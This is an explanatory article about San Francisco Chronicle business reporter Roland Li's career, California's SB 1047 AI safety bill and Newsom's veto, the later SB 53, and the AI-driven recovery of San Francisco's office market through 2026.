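# Roland Li, the San Francisco Chronicle and the Fight over SB 1047

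## Roland Li's career and beat at the San Francisco Chronicle

Roland Li is a business reporter at the San Francisco Chronicle, the city's main daily newspaper. He has covered real estate and the economy of the San Francisco Bay Area since 2015, first for the San Francisco Business Times, a weekly, and then for the Chronicle. He also wrote a 2016 book about professional video gaming.

While Li was at the Chronicle, San Francisco became a center of the artificial intelligence industry. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rents large offices there, and it and several nearby companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. In 2024 these companies were at the center of a political fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety measures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A San Francisco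 newspaper therefore had to cover AI as a local economic story as well as a political one in Sacramento. Li's career had prepared him to cover the economic story.

### From New York to the Chronicle

Li began reporting in January 2007 at New York University's student paper, where he wrote features and album reviews, according to his *Resume*. He studied journalism and history at the university until 2010. In the autumn of 2008 he interned at The Real Deal, a real estate trade magazine, where he compiled commercial deals, brokers' moves and market listings. A year later he began contributing weekly to the Commercial Observer, where he also wrote a section on leases. In July 2010 he joined Real Estate Weekly, where he wrote around five stories a week.

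He then spent a year at the International Business Times, covering economic data and companies such as Boeing and Time Warner, and a little over two years as a freelancer. In January 2015 he started a job at the San Francisco Business Times, which took him to the Bay Area to cover real estate and economic development. He singled out two pieces from his time there, a profile of a grassroots group that favored denser building and a report on new market-rate housing projects in Oakland, which were rare at the time.

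Li also lists the records he regularly uses: company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets; ACRIS, New York City's online register of property documents; and permits from the city's buildings department. These records matter on a property beat because the people who know most about a deal usually have a stake in how it looks. Brokers, for example, want the market to seem busy. A deed identifies a building's buyer even if the buyer doesn't want publicity, and a permit application can reveal a construction plan before any press release.

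Around 2018 the Chronicle hired Li from the Business Times. Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, reported that he would cover real estate and business. In late 2025 Li still described himself on the social network Bluesky as "Business Reporter". Prowly's *Roland Li*, an entry in a commercial database of journalists' contacts, lists him as "Business Reporter & Editor". Li's own description is probably more reliable, since Prowly is an outside vendor and doesn't decide the Chronicle's titles. Both descriptions place him on business, not on technology policy or state politics.

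Li's Bluesky posts from July to October 2025 suggest the range of his beat. He linked to Chronicle stories on Apple's $365 million purchase of a Sunnyvale office complex, a 31% jump in imports at the Port of Oakland, 188 layoffs at Oracle, the sale of two of San Francisco's biggest hotels, a new $240 million university campus in downtown Oakland and a San Francisco studio's sequel to the video game *Hades*. These links are weaker evidence of authorship than bylines, because reporters also share their colleagues' work, but the subjects consistently match the job for which the Chronicle hired him.

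### *Good Luck Have Fun*

Before he joined the Chronicle, Li wrote a book about a young technology industry. *Good Luck Have Fun: The Rise of eSports*, published in June 2016, covers esports, which are organized video-game competitions with professional teams and audiences large enough to fill sports arenas. Li followed the business through the growth of its leading games (Counter-Strike, StarCraft, League of Legends and DOTA 2) and of Twitch, the website where people watch others play, which Amazon bought for around $1 billion. Publishers Weekly's 2016 review, *Good Luck Have Fun*, dwells on Alex Garfield, who discovered Counter-Strike in 2000, joined a team called Evil Geniuses and in 2014 sold an esports company of his own to Amazon. The book also covers the industry's problems, including drug abuse, labor troubles and the hundreds of people who failed for each one who succeeded, according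 to the Video Game Library's *Good Luck Have Fun*, a catalog entry that includes the updated 2017 paperback.

Li had written a feature on competitive gaming at the end of 2011 and an article on video-game betting for the website Polygon in late 2014. He told Talking Biz News that an editor at Skyhorse Publishing, who already wanted a book on competitive gaming, read the betting article and approached him about it. The editor later said he had liked Li's "serious business angle". Other coverage had tended to treat watching people play games as a curiosity.

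The reporting took about a year and a half of weekends and weeknights. Li said he had interviewed over fifty players, team owners, tournament organizers and commentators. His real-estate contacts were no help, and most of the people he wanted had no public email address, so he used LinkedIn and asked those he had already reached to introduce him to others. Asking for introductions is a sensible way into a closed scene, but it tends to lead from friend to friend. Dozens of the people he approached ignored him or dropped out.

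The three major developers, Riot Games, Blizzard Entertainment and Valve Software, all ignored Li's requests or declined to talk, which left the most serious gap in his interviews. He found one former employee each from Blizzard and Riot, and filled in the rest from conferences, speeches and interviews published elsewhere. His interviews are therefore stronger evidence of what players, team owners and organizers did than of why the developers made their decisions. Li acknowledged this and said he hoped the developers would take part in future books.

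Simon Carless, who chose the book for a StoryBundle e-book bundle, called it "carefully reported" on the page selling the bundle. Publishers Weekly, which was not selling the book, also reviewed it favorably, and credited Li with successfully covering the industry's misogyny and how wild the business remained despite millions in new investment.

Li did voice opinions about the esports industry. He told Talking Biz News that an enormous amount of money was flowing into it, that it was "largely unregulated", and that match-fixing and the lack of labor standards were among its huge challenges. He was also an enthusiast who had played since 1994. In his announcement, Li recalled that he had suggested 2011 might be the turning point for esports, and added that the growth had exceeded his optimism.

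### The beat before the AI boom

At the Chronicle, Li covered downtown San Francisco, which was about to empty. The pandemic sent the city's office workers home in 2020, and in February 2021 Salesforce, the software company whose tower stands at the center of the skyline, made part of the change permanent. It announced that employees could choose among three ways of working, and expected most of them to pick a "flex" plan. Malay Mail (2021) quoted its president, Brent Hyder, citing a staff survey in which nearly half wanted to come in only a few times a month, while 80% wanted to keep a connection to a physical space. The survey was mostly bad news for landlords, because people who come in a few times a month still need an office, but a smaller one.

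Office leases usually run for years, so a company that needs less space often cannot give it back early. It can sublease the space to another company, whose rent covers some of what it still pays the building's owner. Li posted in September 2025 that Elon Musk's company X had found the first subtenant, a vehicle-automation firm called Motive, for its former San Francisco headquarters.

Subleases also complicate the vacancy rate, the share of a city's office space that is empty or on offer. Suppose a tower has 20 floors, of which two have no tenant and four others are being advertised for sublease by their tenants. The vacancy rate is 10% if a broker counts only the floors without a tenant, and 30% if the broker adds the sublease floors. Neither figure is a mistake, but because brokers differ in what they count, a rise or fall in the rate is meaningful only when both figures come from the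 same broker.

Converting empty offices into apartments was hard in San Francisco in 2021 and stayed hard, even though the city was short of homes. CoStar News' *Real estate pros hope new San Francisco law makes office conversions feasible* (2025) identified the city's last significant conversion as 100 Van Ness Avenue, a former office tower that became 418 apartments in 2015. No comparable project had followed, even during the emptiest years in downtown's recent history.

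The city's own charges were part of the reason. In The Bond Buyer's *Office conversions pitched for California housing woes*, a San Francisco official called the combination of property tax, transfer tax (a one-time charge on the sale of a property) and affordable-housing requirements "just prohibitive". In 2023, the city cut roughly 33% of its impact fees, which developers pay toward public services, and 40% of its affordable-housing fees. Voters waived the transfer tax for converted offices in March 2024, and in February 2025 a committee of the city's legislature recommended dropping impact fees for conversions. The official admitted that the city could not control interest rates or construction costs.

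Building prices meanwhile fell sharply. Li reported that the record label Empire paid $22.5 million for a vacant historic building downtown that had sold for $82 million in 2019, a drop of nearly three quarters. Lower prices should make conversion to housing easier by leaving buyers more money for construction, but some buildings are poorly suited to it at any price. In September 2025, Li reported that experts doubted the San Francisco Centre, a downtown mall that was 93% empty, would be converted to housing as other dead malls had been.

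In the spring of 2023, people connected a murder to the fear that downtown was past saving. An attacker stabbed Bob Lee, the founder of the payment service Cash App, to death in the early hours of 4 April. Technology executives and investors, including Musk, were furious. They treated the killing as a random mugging and accused city officials of failing to protect the public, as KCRW's *Cash App founder stabbing reignites SF public safety debate* recounts. Nine days later, the police announced an arrest. Fortune (2023) reported that the suspect was a fellow tech worker who knew Lee, and that the district attorney had publicly criticized Musk for his tweets.

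The figures did not support the idea of a sudden wave of killing either. BBC's *Bob Lee killing highlights San Francisco crime fears* put the number of murders at 56 in each of the two previous years, with 2023 on course for something similar. But murder counts leave out theft and street disorder, and the BBC's correspondent found parts of the city unsettling at night and noted that many television crews filmed with armed guards. The executives may therefore have been partly right about conditions on the streets, even though they were wrong about this killing.

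Susie Neilson, a data reporter at the Chronicle, explained to KCRW why the episode mattered for the local economy. Economists had predicted a "doom loop" for San Francisco, in which fewer people come downtown, so shops close, which gives people fewer reasons to come. If they were right, a false story about crime could do real damage by keeping people away. Any doom loop would show up in the office leases, store closures and hotel sales that Li covered.

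### What a reporter's record can reveal

A news reporter's published work shows which subjects the reporter covers, though an editor may have assigned them. It also shows whom the reporter talks to, since news articles normally attribute their claims, and how the reporter handles self-interested claims. Li's posts include a few small examples of the last. When brokers began marketing the area around X's old headquarters as "Lower Hayes", Li called it the "troubled Mid-Market area" and attributed the new name to the brokers. In August 2025, Li posted that Newsom's office disputed an auditor's finding that remote work could save the state $225 million a year, and added the relevant fact that Newsom had ordered state workers back for four days a week but delayed the order until 2026.

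Li also mentioned AI in a July 2025 post, which said that San Francisco apartment rents had risen 11% in a year, the fastest rise in the country, and named AI as one cause, along with the return to offices and a shortage of new building. The post treats AI as a source of well-paid tenants, which has no bearing on whether frontier models are dangerous or whether California should regulate them.

This kind of evidence cannot show Li's private views on AI risk. American newspapers generally keep news reporting apart from editorials and opinion columns, and expect news reporters to leave their own politics out of their articles. Two reporters with opposite views on AI should therefore write much the same story about an office lease, and Li's silence on AI risk doesn't mean he is indifferent to it. On *About*, an old page on his personal website, he professed a fascination with the "interplay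 between technology, business and culture" but didn't mention AI risk. He did give an opinion in 2016, when he said esports were largely unregulated, but he was discussing match-fixing and working conditions, so the remark doesn't establish a view on SB 1047.

Headlines are also poor evidence, because editors often write or change them. On 28 August 2025 Li posted that San Francisco's international tourism would drop that year and that experts blamed President Trump's hostility to the world. According to the headline on the linked article, the city's tourism would grow despite that hostility. Both were accurate, since domestic visitors and conferences more than made up for the drop in foreign visitors. A reader who saw only one could easily have misjudged the article and its author's outlook.

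Several people at the Chronicle covered these subjects. In September 2023 the paper hired Laura Waxmann, like Li a former Business Times reporter, to cover commercial real estate (Roush, 2023, *SF Chronicle hires Waxmann to cover commercial real estate*). That December, Chase DiFeliciantonio, then a technology reporter at the Chronicle, was the guest on a local radio program about whether AI would rescue San Francisco from the doom loop or end civilization (KALW, 2023, *Impact of AI Industry Hub in SF/Spark Joy over the Holidays*). So when another outlet writes that "the Chronicle reported" something about an AI company, the reporter may not have been Li.

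## The SB 1047 fight and Newsom's veto

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, opposed SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author. The letter cited two of Li's articles, both written years before the bill, to give examples of companies escaping California's "perceived business hostility". In December 2020 Li reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise was moving its headquarters from Silicon Valley to Houston, and in October 2021 that Tesla was leaving Palo Alto for Austin. The first article's headline gave the company's reasons as saving costs and recruiting talent, so it supports only part of Andreessen Horowitz's point.

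No article about SB 1047 itself is known to carry Li's byline, but the Chronicle did cover the bill. In its report on the veto, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the nonprofit news site CalMatters linked to a Chronicle story about members of Congress urging Newsom to reject the bill. That story is credited to the paper.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state senate, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The analysis opened with a June 2024 letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies had "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

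The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million. Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further to adapt it, took on the same duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. The bill applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based.

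Wiener limited the bill to what it called critical harms. These were the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes that a model committed autonomously; and anything of comparable severity. The cyberattacks and autonomous crimes counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill did not cover deepfakes or biased hiring software.

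Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a "safety and security protocol" that set out its testing procedures, and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and submit a statement of compliance. The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and would have given legal protection to employees who reported safety problems.

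Developers would have submitted their safety plans to the state attorney general, who would also have enforced the law. Wiener's office told The Voice of San Francisco that the attorney general could act if a model caused severe harm, or if a developer's negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. The second power was more useful for prevention because the attorney general could use it before anyone was harmed. In the version that Andreessen Horowitz criticized, the penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, those penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek an order to shut down or delete the model.

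Few people fought over the bill's provision for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have given startups and researchers cheap access to computing power.

### The August amendments and the votes

On 15 August 2024 Wiener rewrote parts of the bill, partly on the advice of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. He dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and left oversight to a nine-member board inside an existing state agency. He also removed the penalty of perjury, so executives would no longer have risked a criminal charge over what they certified about their models' dangers.

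A third change was to the legal standard, from "reasonable assurance" that a developer's models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm to "reasonable care". The new test was more familiar to companies, because courts have long used it in negligence cases to decide whether a person took the precautions a sensible person would have taken. Critics still thought the burden too heavy, while supporters replied that AI developers already owed this duty under existing law. If the supporters were right, the bill's main additions were the written protocol, the audit and the attorney general's power to act before anyone was hurt.

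The Senate had passed the earlier version 32–1 on 21 May, and two Assembly committees then approved it 8–0 and 9–1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The full Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30–9 the next day. Senate no votes rose from one to nine even though the amendments had eased the requirements on developers. The most likely reason is that the campaign against the bill had grown over the summer.

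Some sources give other counts for the last two votes. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* gave the Assembly vote as 41–16. Wiener's press releases gave the Assembly vote as 49–15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate vote as 29–9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). California legislators can add or change votes after the roll call if the outcome stays the same, which probably explains the differences. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the 48 Assembly members who voted yes, including both of San Francisco's, Matt Haney and Phil Ting.

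The exact count had some practical importance because overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate vote for the bill met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short.

### The case against the bill

The Andreessen Horowitz letter of 2 August is the most detailed attack on SB 1047, though Wiener removed several of the provisions it criticized two weeks later. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the bill would reach startups despite the $100 million threshold. Many AI startups had already raised more than that to train their models, and the computing used in training was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 within a year.

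Ramaswamy added that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But the bill used that lower figure only for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the three models had reached it in their original training, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. The point about growth was better founded, but it applied to only half of the test. A developer also had to spend over $100 million on a single model, and a startup with that much to spend is large by most standards, though small compared with Google.

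He had a stronger argument about companies that build on other people's models. The August text set no minimum cost or computing power for some kinds of modified copy, so a startup that slightly altered a covered model might have been subject to the law. A startup could also lose access to a model overnight if the attorney general had it shut down. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning addressed much of the first complaint, but the amendments did not address the second.

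Ramaswamy also objected that developers had to build the shutdown ability before training, when they could not yet know whether the bill would cover a model, and that hackers might exploit it. The first objection is weak, because a company about to spend $100 million on computing generally budgets for it beforehand. The second is a real engineering concern, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off.

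Open models posed a harder problem because their developers, including Meta, let anyone download and alter them and cannot recall the copies. Opponents feared that developers would stop publishing models if they faced liability for what strangers did with them. In a letter to Robert Rivas, the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats argued that the bill would push developers toward closed models, although openness lets outsiders check a system for faults. They also predicted that the bill would have a "minimal effect" on people trying to build weapons, who could download a modified model published in another state. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, thought instead that safer open models would attract more developers because harm and liability would both be less likely. Neither side had much evidence, since no comparable law had been tried on models this large.

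The members of Congress were unusual opponents because they were Democrats asking a Democratic governor to veto a Democratic bill. Eight of them, all Californians, signed a letter to Newsom on 15 August. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told him the bill had "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represented San Francisco, separately called the bill "ill-informed".

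On 21 August, six days after the amendments, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its own letter, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should pursue it. He wrote that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states competing for the few people who understand these risks would spread that expertise thinner. He preferred a single set of federal rules to a "patchwork of state laws", but was content to leave deepfakes, bias in hiring and the building of data centers to the states.

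Kwon then warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to leave California for better prospects. He quoted Lofgren's fear that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. He gave no figures for either prediction and did not say that OpenAI would leave. He also did not identify any part of the safety protocol or the audit that the company could not carry out.

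Wiener had an effective reply to the threat that companies would leave. He said the bill applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they were based, as *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported shortly before the Assembly vote. On this reading, a developer that moved to Austin would have had the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed. Ramaswamy found no requirement in the text that a developer have any connection to California, and concluded both that the bill was open to constitutional challenge and that companies could avoid it by moving. A court would probably have had to settle the question. Even if Wiener was right, a founder who disliked the state's general direction might still have left, but it is hard to attribute such a decision to any one bill.

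OpenAI's preference for federal rules had a different weakness. In the summer of 2024, the federal measures Kwon listed were an executive order, voluntary commitments and bills Congress had not passed. Waiting for Congress meant relying, at least for a time, on companies' promises.

### The case for it

Supporters based much of their argument on promises that leading developers, including OpenAI, had made to the White House in 2023 to test their models for dangerous abilities. Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" measure because it would turn such commitments into law. The bill would have required little extra work from companies that were already testing their models, and it would have let the attorney general take action against those that cut corners to beat a rival to market.

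He also rejected the charge that the harms the bill addressed were fantasy. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause them, and gave attacks on the electric grid and chemical weapons as examples. Andreessen Horowitz had argued against the bill by noting that federal law already made it a crime to build such weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. But Wiener's bill covered the company whose product might make an attack easier, and which could do something about it in advance, whereas criminal law deals with the attacker.

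Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, backed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) contrasted them with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, who opposed it. With experts both for and against the bill, neither side could fairly accuse the other of not understanding the technology.

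Anthropic's judgement deserves particular weight because the bill would have applied to its own future models. The company had asked for substantial changes and got some of them. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this" and still found parts of the bill worrying or ambiguous. This narrow endorsement shows that at least one frontier developer thought it could accept the rules. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models, supported the bill as well.

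On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve SB 1047. Some of them were publicly contradicting their own employers' official positions. But the signatories were a very small, self-selected fraction of the companies' combined staff, so the letter cannot show what most AI workers thought.

### Lobbying and polls

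From January to June 2024, Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's legislature, governor's office and state agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The money covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, so the share spent on this bill is unknown. The figure also leaves out spending during the amendments, the final votes and the wait for Newsom's decision, which all came after June.

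Much of the pressure came in letters. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". The Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and the youth group Encode sponsored the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote in support, and over 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement for it. Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system". He described it, perhaps jokingly, as the kind of decision that depends on how persuasive the last caller was.

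Each side also had a poll. The California Chamber of Commerce found that 28% of respondents supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. In late August the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, found about 70% support, with a margin of error of around four points. The wording of the questions explains most of the roughly 40-point gap in support, which is far too large to be the result of opinion shifting over a summer.

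The Chamber's pollsters told respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state regulatory agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". They added that some people thought such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. They did not mention any danger the bill was meant to prevent. Wiener removed the new agency from the bill on 15 August, and the $100 million threshold excluded nearly every company that an ordinary respondent would call a small startup.

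The institute's pollsters described a law that would require developers of advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". This description was closer to the text of the bill, but it left out every cost, and few people will defend a company that causes a catastrophe after failing to take precautions. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so both polls measured reactions to the pollsters' descriptions. The institute's result is the better guide to what Californians thought of the bill's central idea, but it is little help in judging how they would have weighed that idea against a fair account of the costs.

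### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable penalties. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's standards also did not depend on whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so even trivial uses of a large model would have faced strict requirements.

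Newsom's objection has some merit, since size is only a rough measure of danger. But limiting the bill to large models also kept most startups out of it. A law that followed his reasoning would have had to cover some small models, and therefore some of the small companies whose interests Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator said they were defending. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill would cover too many developers, the opposite of Newsom's objection.

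The opponents welcomed the veto anyway. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Pelosi thanked Newsom on X for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Google and Meta, however, had also opposed the bill. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren repeated her view that AI rules should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* accused Wiener of trying to make developers "guarantee" that their models would never cause certain harms. This was wrong, because even the bill's earlier text said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, and the final version required only reasonable care.

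In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations". He also called it a missed opportunity for California to lead as it had on data privacy and net neutrality, where the state had passed its own laws when Congress had not. The legislature did not override the veto.

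Newsom had promised to work with outside experts, including Fei-Fei Li, and he convened a working group on frontier AI. Wiener turned its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and establishes a public computing cluster. SB 1047 contained earlier versions of all four provisions.

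SB 53 has no shutdown requirement or compulsory yearly audit, and it does not make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care against a catastrophe. A company can comply by publishing a modest safety plan and following it. The law lets outsiders read the plan and compare it with those of other developers, which they could not do when companies kept their plans private.

Like the old bill, the new law focuses on the largest developers, which was Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047. That he signed it anyway suggests that the old bill's liability provisions and direct controls on models had weighed more heavily with him than his veto message implied, although the working group's backing may have made the second bill easier to sign. Lofgren and OpenAI had told Wiener that AI legislation belonged in Congress. In October 2025 he announced that he was running for San Francisco's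 seat in the House of Representatives.

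## San Francisco's AI office boom and OpenAI as a local company

In August 2024 OpenAI warned Wiener that SB 1047 would drive engineers and founders out of California. Less than five weeks later, news broke that the company had leased a 315,000-square-foot building in San Francisco, its second large office deal there in a year. Leases like this are some of the best evidence of where AI companies went, and the Chronicle reported several of the largest.

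It is unclear which of those reports, if any, Li wrote. The outlets that repeated them credited the Chronicle without naming a reporter. Laura Waxmann, the paper's commercial real estate reporter, is at least as likely as Li to have written them. She wrote an August 2026 story about a startup moving into a building that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI both once occupied.

Much of this reporting relies on anonymous sources. In an early 2026 Chronicle story, which GovTech republished as *San Francisco’s Next Office Revival May Be Powered by AI*, "sources familiar with the negotiations" described two pending deals near the Mission Bay district. Together AI, which sells computing services to developers, was in talks for 150,000 square feet, and the robotics startup Physical Intelligence was close to taking about 60,000 from Airbnb. Neither startup answered the paper's questions, and Airbnb declined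 to comment. Landlords and brokers sometimes have a reason to leak such talks, since news of one tenant can prompt another to move faster. But the sources were right about Together AI, which signed a six-year lease for that amount of space, according to CRE Daily's *San Francisco Office Leasing Surges*.

Early reports about OpenAI also named the right buildings but underestimated the space. In October 2023, KALW (2023) reported a pending sublease from Uber of around 445,000 square feet, and OpenAI took 486,600. According to The Real Deal's *OpenAI eyes 250K sf of former Dropbox HQ offices in SF* (2026), the Chronicle reported talks over 200,000 to 250,000 square feet at 1800 Owens Street, where OpenAI took about 280,000. These examples may make the reporters' sources look slightly more reliable than they were, because failed talks tend to drop out of the news.

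### The market from 2023 to 2026

San Francisco's office vacancy rate reached a record 33.9% in the third quarter of 2023, according to a Chronicle report cited by Fortune (2023). Tenants and landlords were offering nearly 30 million square feet, enough for about 150,000 workers. KALW attributed an estimate of 30 million square feet to the brokerage CBRE, so the 33.9% is probably CBRE's as well. A few months later, Fortune (2024) reported an "all-time high" of 32% for the fourth quarter. That is lower than the third-quarter figure, so the two must come from different counts.

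CBRE's preliminary office vacancy rate for September 2024 was 37.3%, another record, as The Real Deal (2024) reported. Vacancy had therefore kept rising for about a year after OpenAI's deal with Uber. Bartholomew (2023) had reported that experts expected this despite the new AI tenants. AI startups were expanding, but many other companies were still shrinking their offices. CBRE's rate then fell to 34.7% by the second quarter of 2025 and 29.7% a year later, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026).

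CBRE earns money from leases, so it isn't a neutral observer. It represented the owners of a downtown tower where OpenAI rented space in November 2026. But it also reported the record vacancy of 2024, which was bad news for landlords, so there is little reason to think it skews its figures.

San Francisco's office vacancy rate fell five percentage points in the year to mid-2026, the largest drop in any major American city. CBRE's Colin Yasukochi credited AI companies with most of the drop. They had accounted for 30% of all leasing since 2023 but more than three quarters of net absorption, which is the space tenants newly occupy minus the space they give up. The shares differ because a renewal counts as leasing but doesn't fill empty space. The accounting firm PwC, for example, renewed its lease on 196,356 square feet, which added to the leasing total but didn't reduce vacancy.

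For the same reason, leasing totals make the recovery look bigger than it is. Tenants leased 7 million square feet in the first half of 2026, by CBRE's count, but net absorption was only 2.9 million, though that was still more than in all of 2025. Net absorption fell from about 2.3 million square feet in the first quarter, calculated by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total, to 646,000 in the second. A few large deals can change a quarter's total, so this may not have been a real slowdown.

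Newmark, another brokerage, counted 6.4 million square feet of leasing by the end of May. At that pace the year's total would reach 15.3 million and rival the 1996 peak, according to The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026). CBRE's half-year figure implies a total of 14 million.

In November 2026, *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) gave a vacancy rate of 26.8%, from the property data company Yardi. Yardi and CBRE may count vacancy differently, so the gap between this figure and CBRE's 29.7% from the summer doesn't necessarily mean that vacancy fell another three points. Even in July, *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south* (Neely, 2026) put the citywide rate anywhere from 28% to 32%. The safest statement about late 2026 is the Chronicle's, which SFist repeated that November,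 that the rate had dropped below 30% for the first time since the pandemic.

### An uneven recovery

Much of the office space that AI companies have taken was space that older technology companies no longer wanted. Airbnb once occupied about 600,000 square feet in several buildings near Mission Bay and now occupies one of them. Scale AI subleased roughly 175,000 square feet of the space Airbnb left. The video game company Zynga listed much of its 185,000-square-foot office for sublease in 2021 and moved to a much smaller one in San Mateo the next year. Anthropic took over Slack's former headquarters. Older technology companies were still cutting jobs in 2025, when Li posted about the layoffs at Oracle.

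These subleases reduce vacancy only in the figures of brokers who count sublease space as vacant, because Airbnb or Uber was already paying rent on the floors. But they still bring workers back to buildings that had been quiet.

The best buildings have recovered much faster than the rest. Rents for the most desirable offices, generally those with views of the bay, rose 40% in a year to $140 per square foot, according to JLL brokerage figures reported by Neely. Only about 5% of that space was vacant. But these offices make up roughly a million of the city's nearly 90 million square feet, and the average asking rent was $66.

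San Francisco also has large office tenants outside AI. The city government signed the biggest lease since 2018, for 502,000 square feet at 1455 Market Street. The Real Deal's *Hudson Pacific lands SF’s biggest office lease in nearly a decade* (2026) noted that this topped OpenAI's deal with Uber. AI companies wanted 3.1 million of the 8.9 million square feet that tenants were looking for in mid-2026, or about a third.

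The property software company VTS found that office demand in San Francisco had also passed its 2018 and 2019 level (Neely, 2026, *San Francisco is only US gateway market to eclipse pre-pandemic office demand*). Despite the headline, the article says that New York had passed its old level too.

Kaufman, who runs a property company, warned that San Francisco had staked its housing market, workers and lenders on "one bet", because so few companies were behind the recovery. AI companies held 8.75 million square feet, or 13.4% of the city's occupied office space, according to CRE Daily. Its later headline, *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco’s Office Market* (2026), gives a lower share, probably because it includes empty offices in the total. If every AI company gave up its space, vacancy would rise by about ten points from CBRE's 29.7% and pass the 2024 record. OpenAI and Anthropic together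 rent a little over 2 million square feet, so losing only those two would add about two and a half points, a setback that wouldn't undo the recovery. The greater danger is a fall in investment that hits all the AI companies at once.

Many of the smaller companies could leave quickly. The Real Deal (2025) reported 83 AI leases in the first ten months or so of 2025, with an average size of 16,655 square feet. Most had terms of under three years, because the companies were wary of growing too fast. Short leases let startups move to bigger offices or leave if they fail. Anthropic, by contrast, has a 13-year lease at 300 Howard Street. Kaufman, citing the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that it had about 5,300 employees in late September 2026, up from 940 less than two years earlier.

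The boom has also complicated the city's plans to turn offices into homes. An owner who expects an AI tenant has less reason to attempt a difficult conversion. Brinklow (2026), in *How SF's AI Boom Could Sideline Downtown Housing*, reported that officials promised to keep pushing for more homes, but taxes on commercial property help fund the city. San Francisco therefore benefits financially from the same demand that could crowd out downtown housing. Kaufman put the rise in home prices at 29% in a year.

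### OpenAI's offices

About a year after it was founded, OpenAI moved into a landmark 1902 building in San Francisco under an agreement with Musk, one of its founders. It had left by August 2024, according to The Real Deal (2024). It had already begun assembling a much larger set of offices in Mission Bay, a district previously known for biotechnology.

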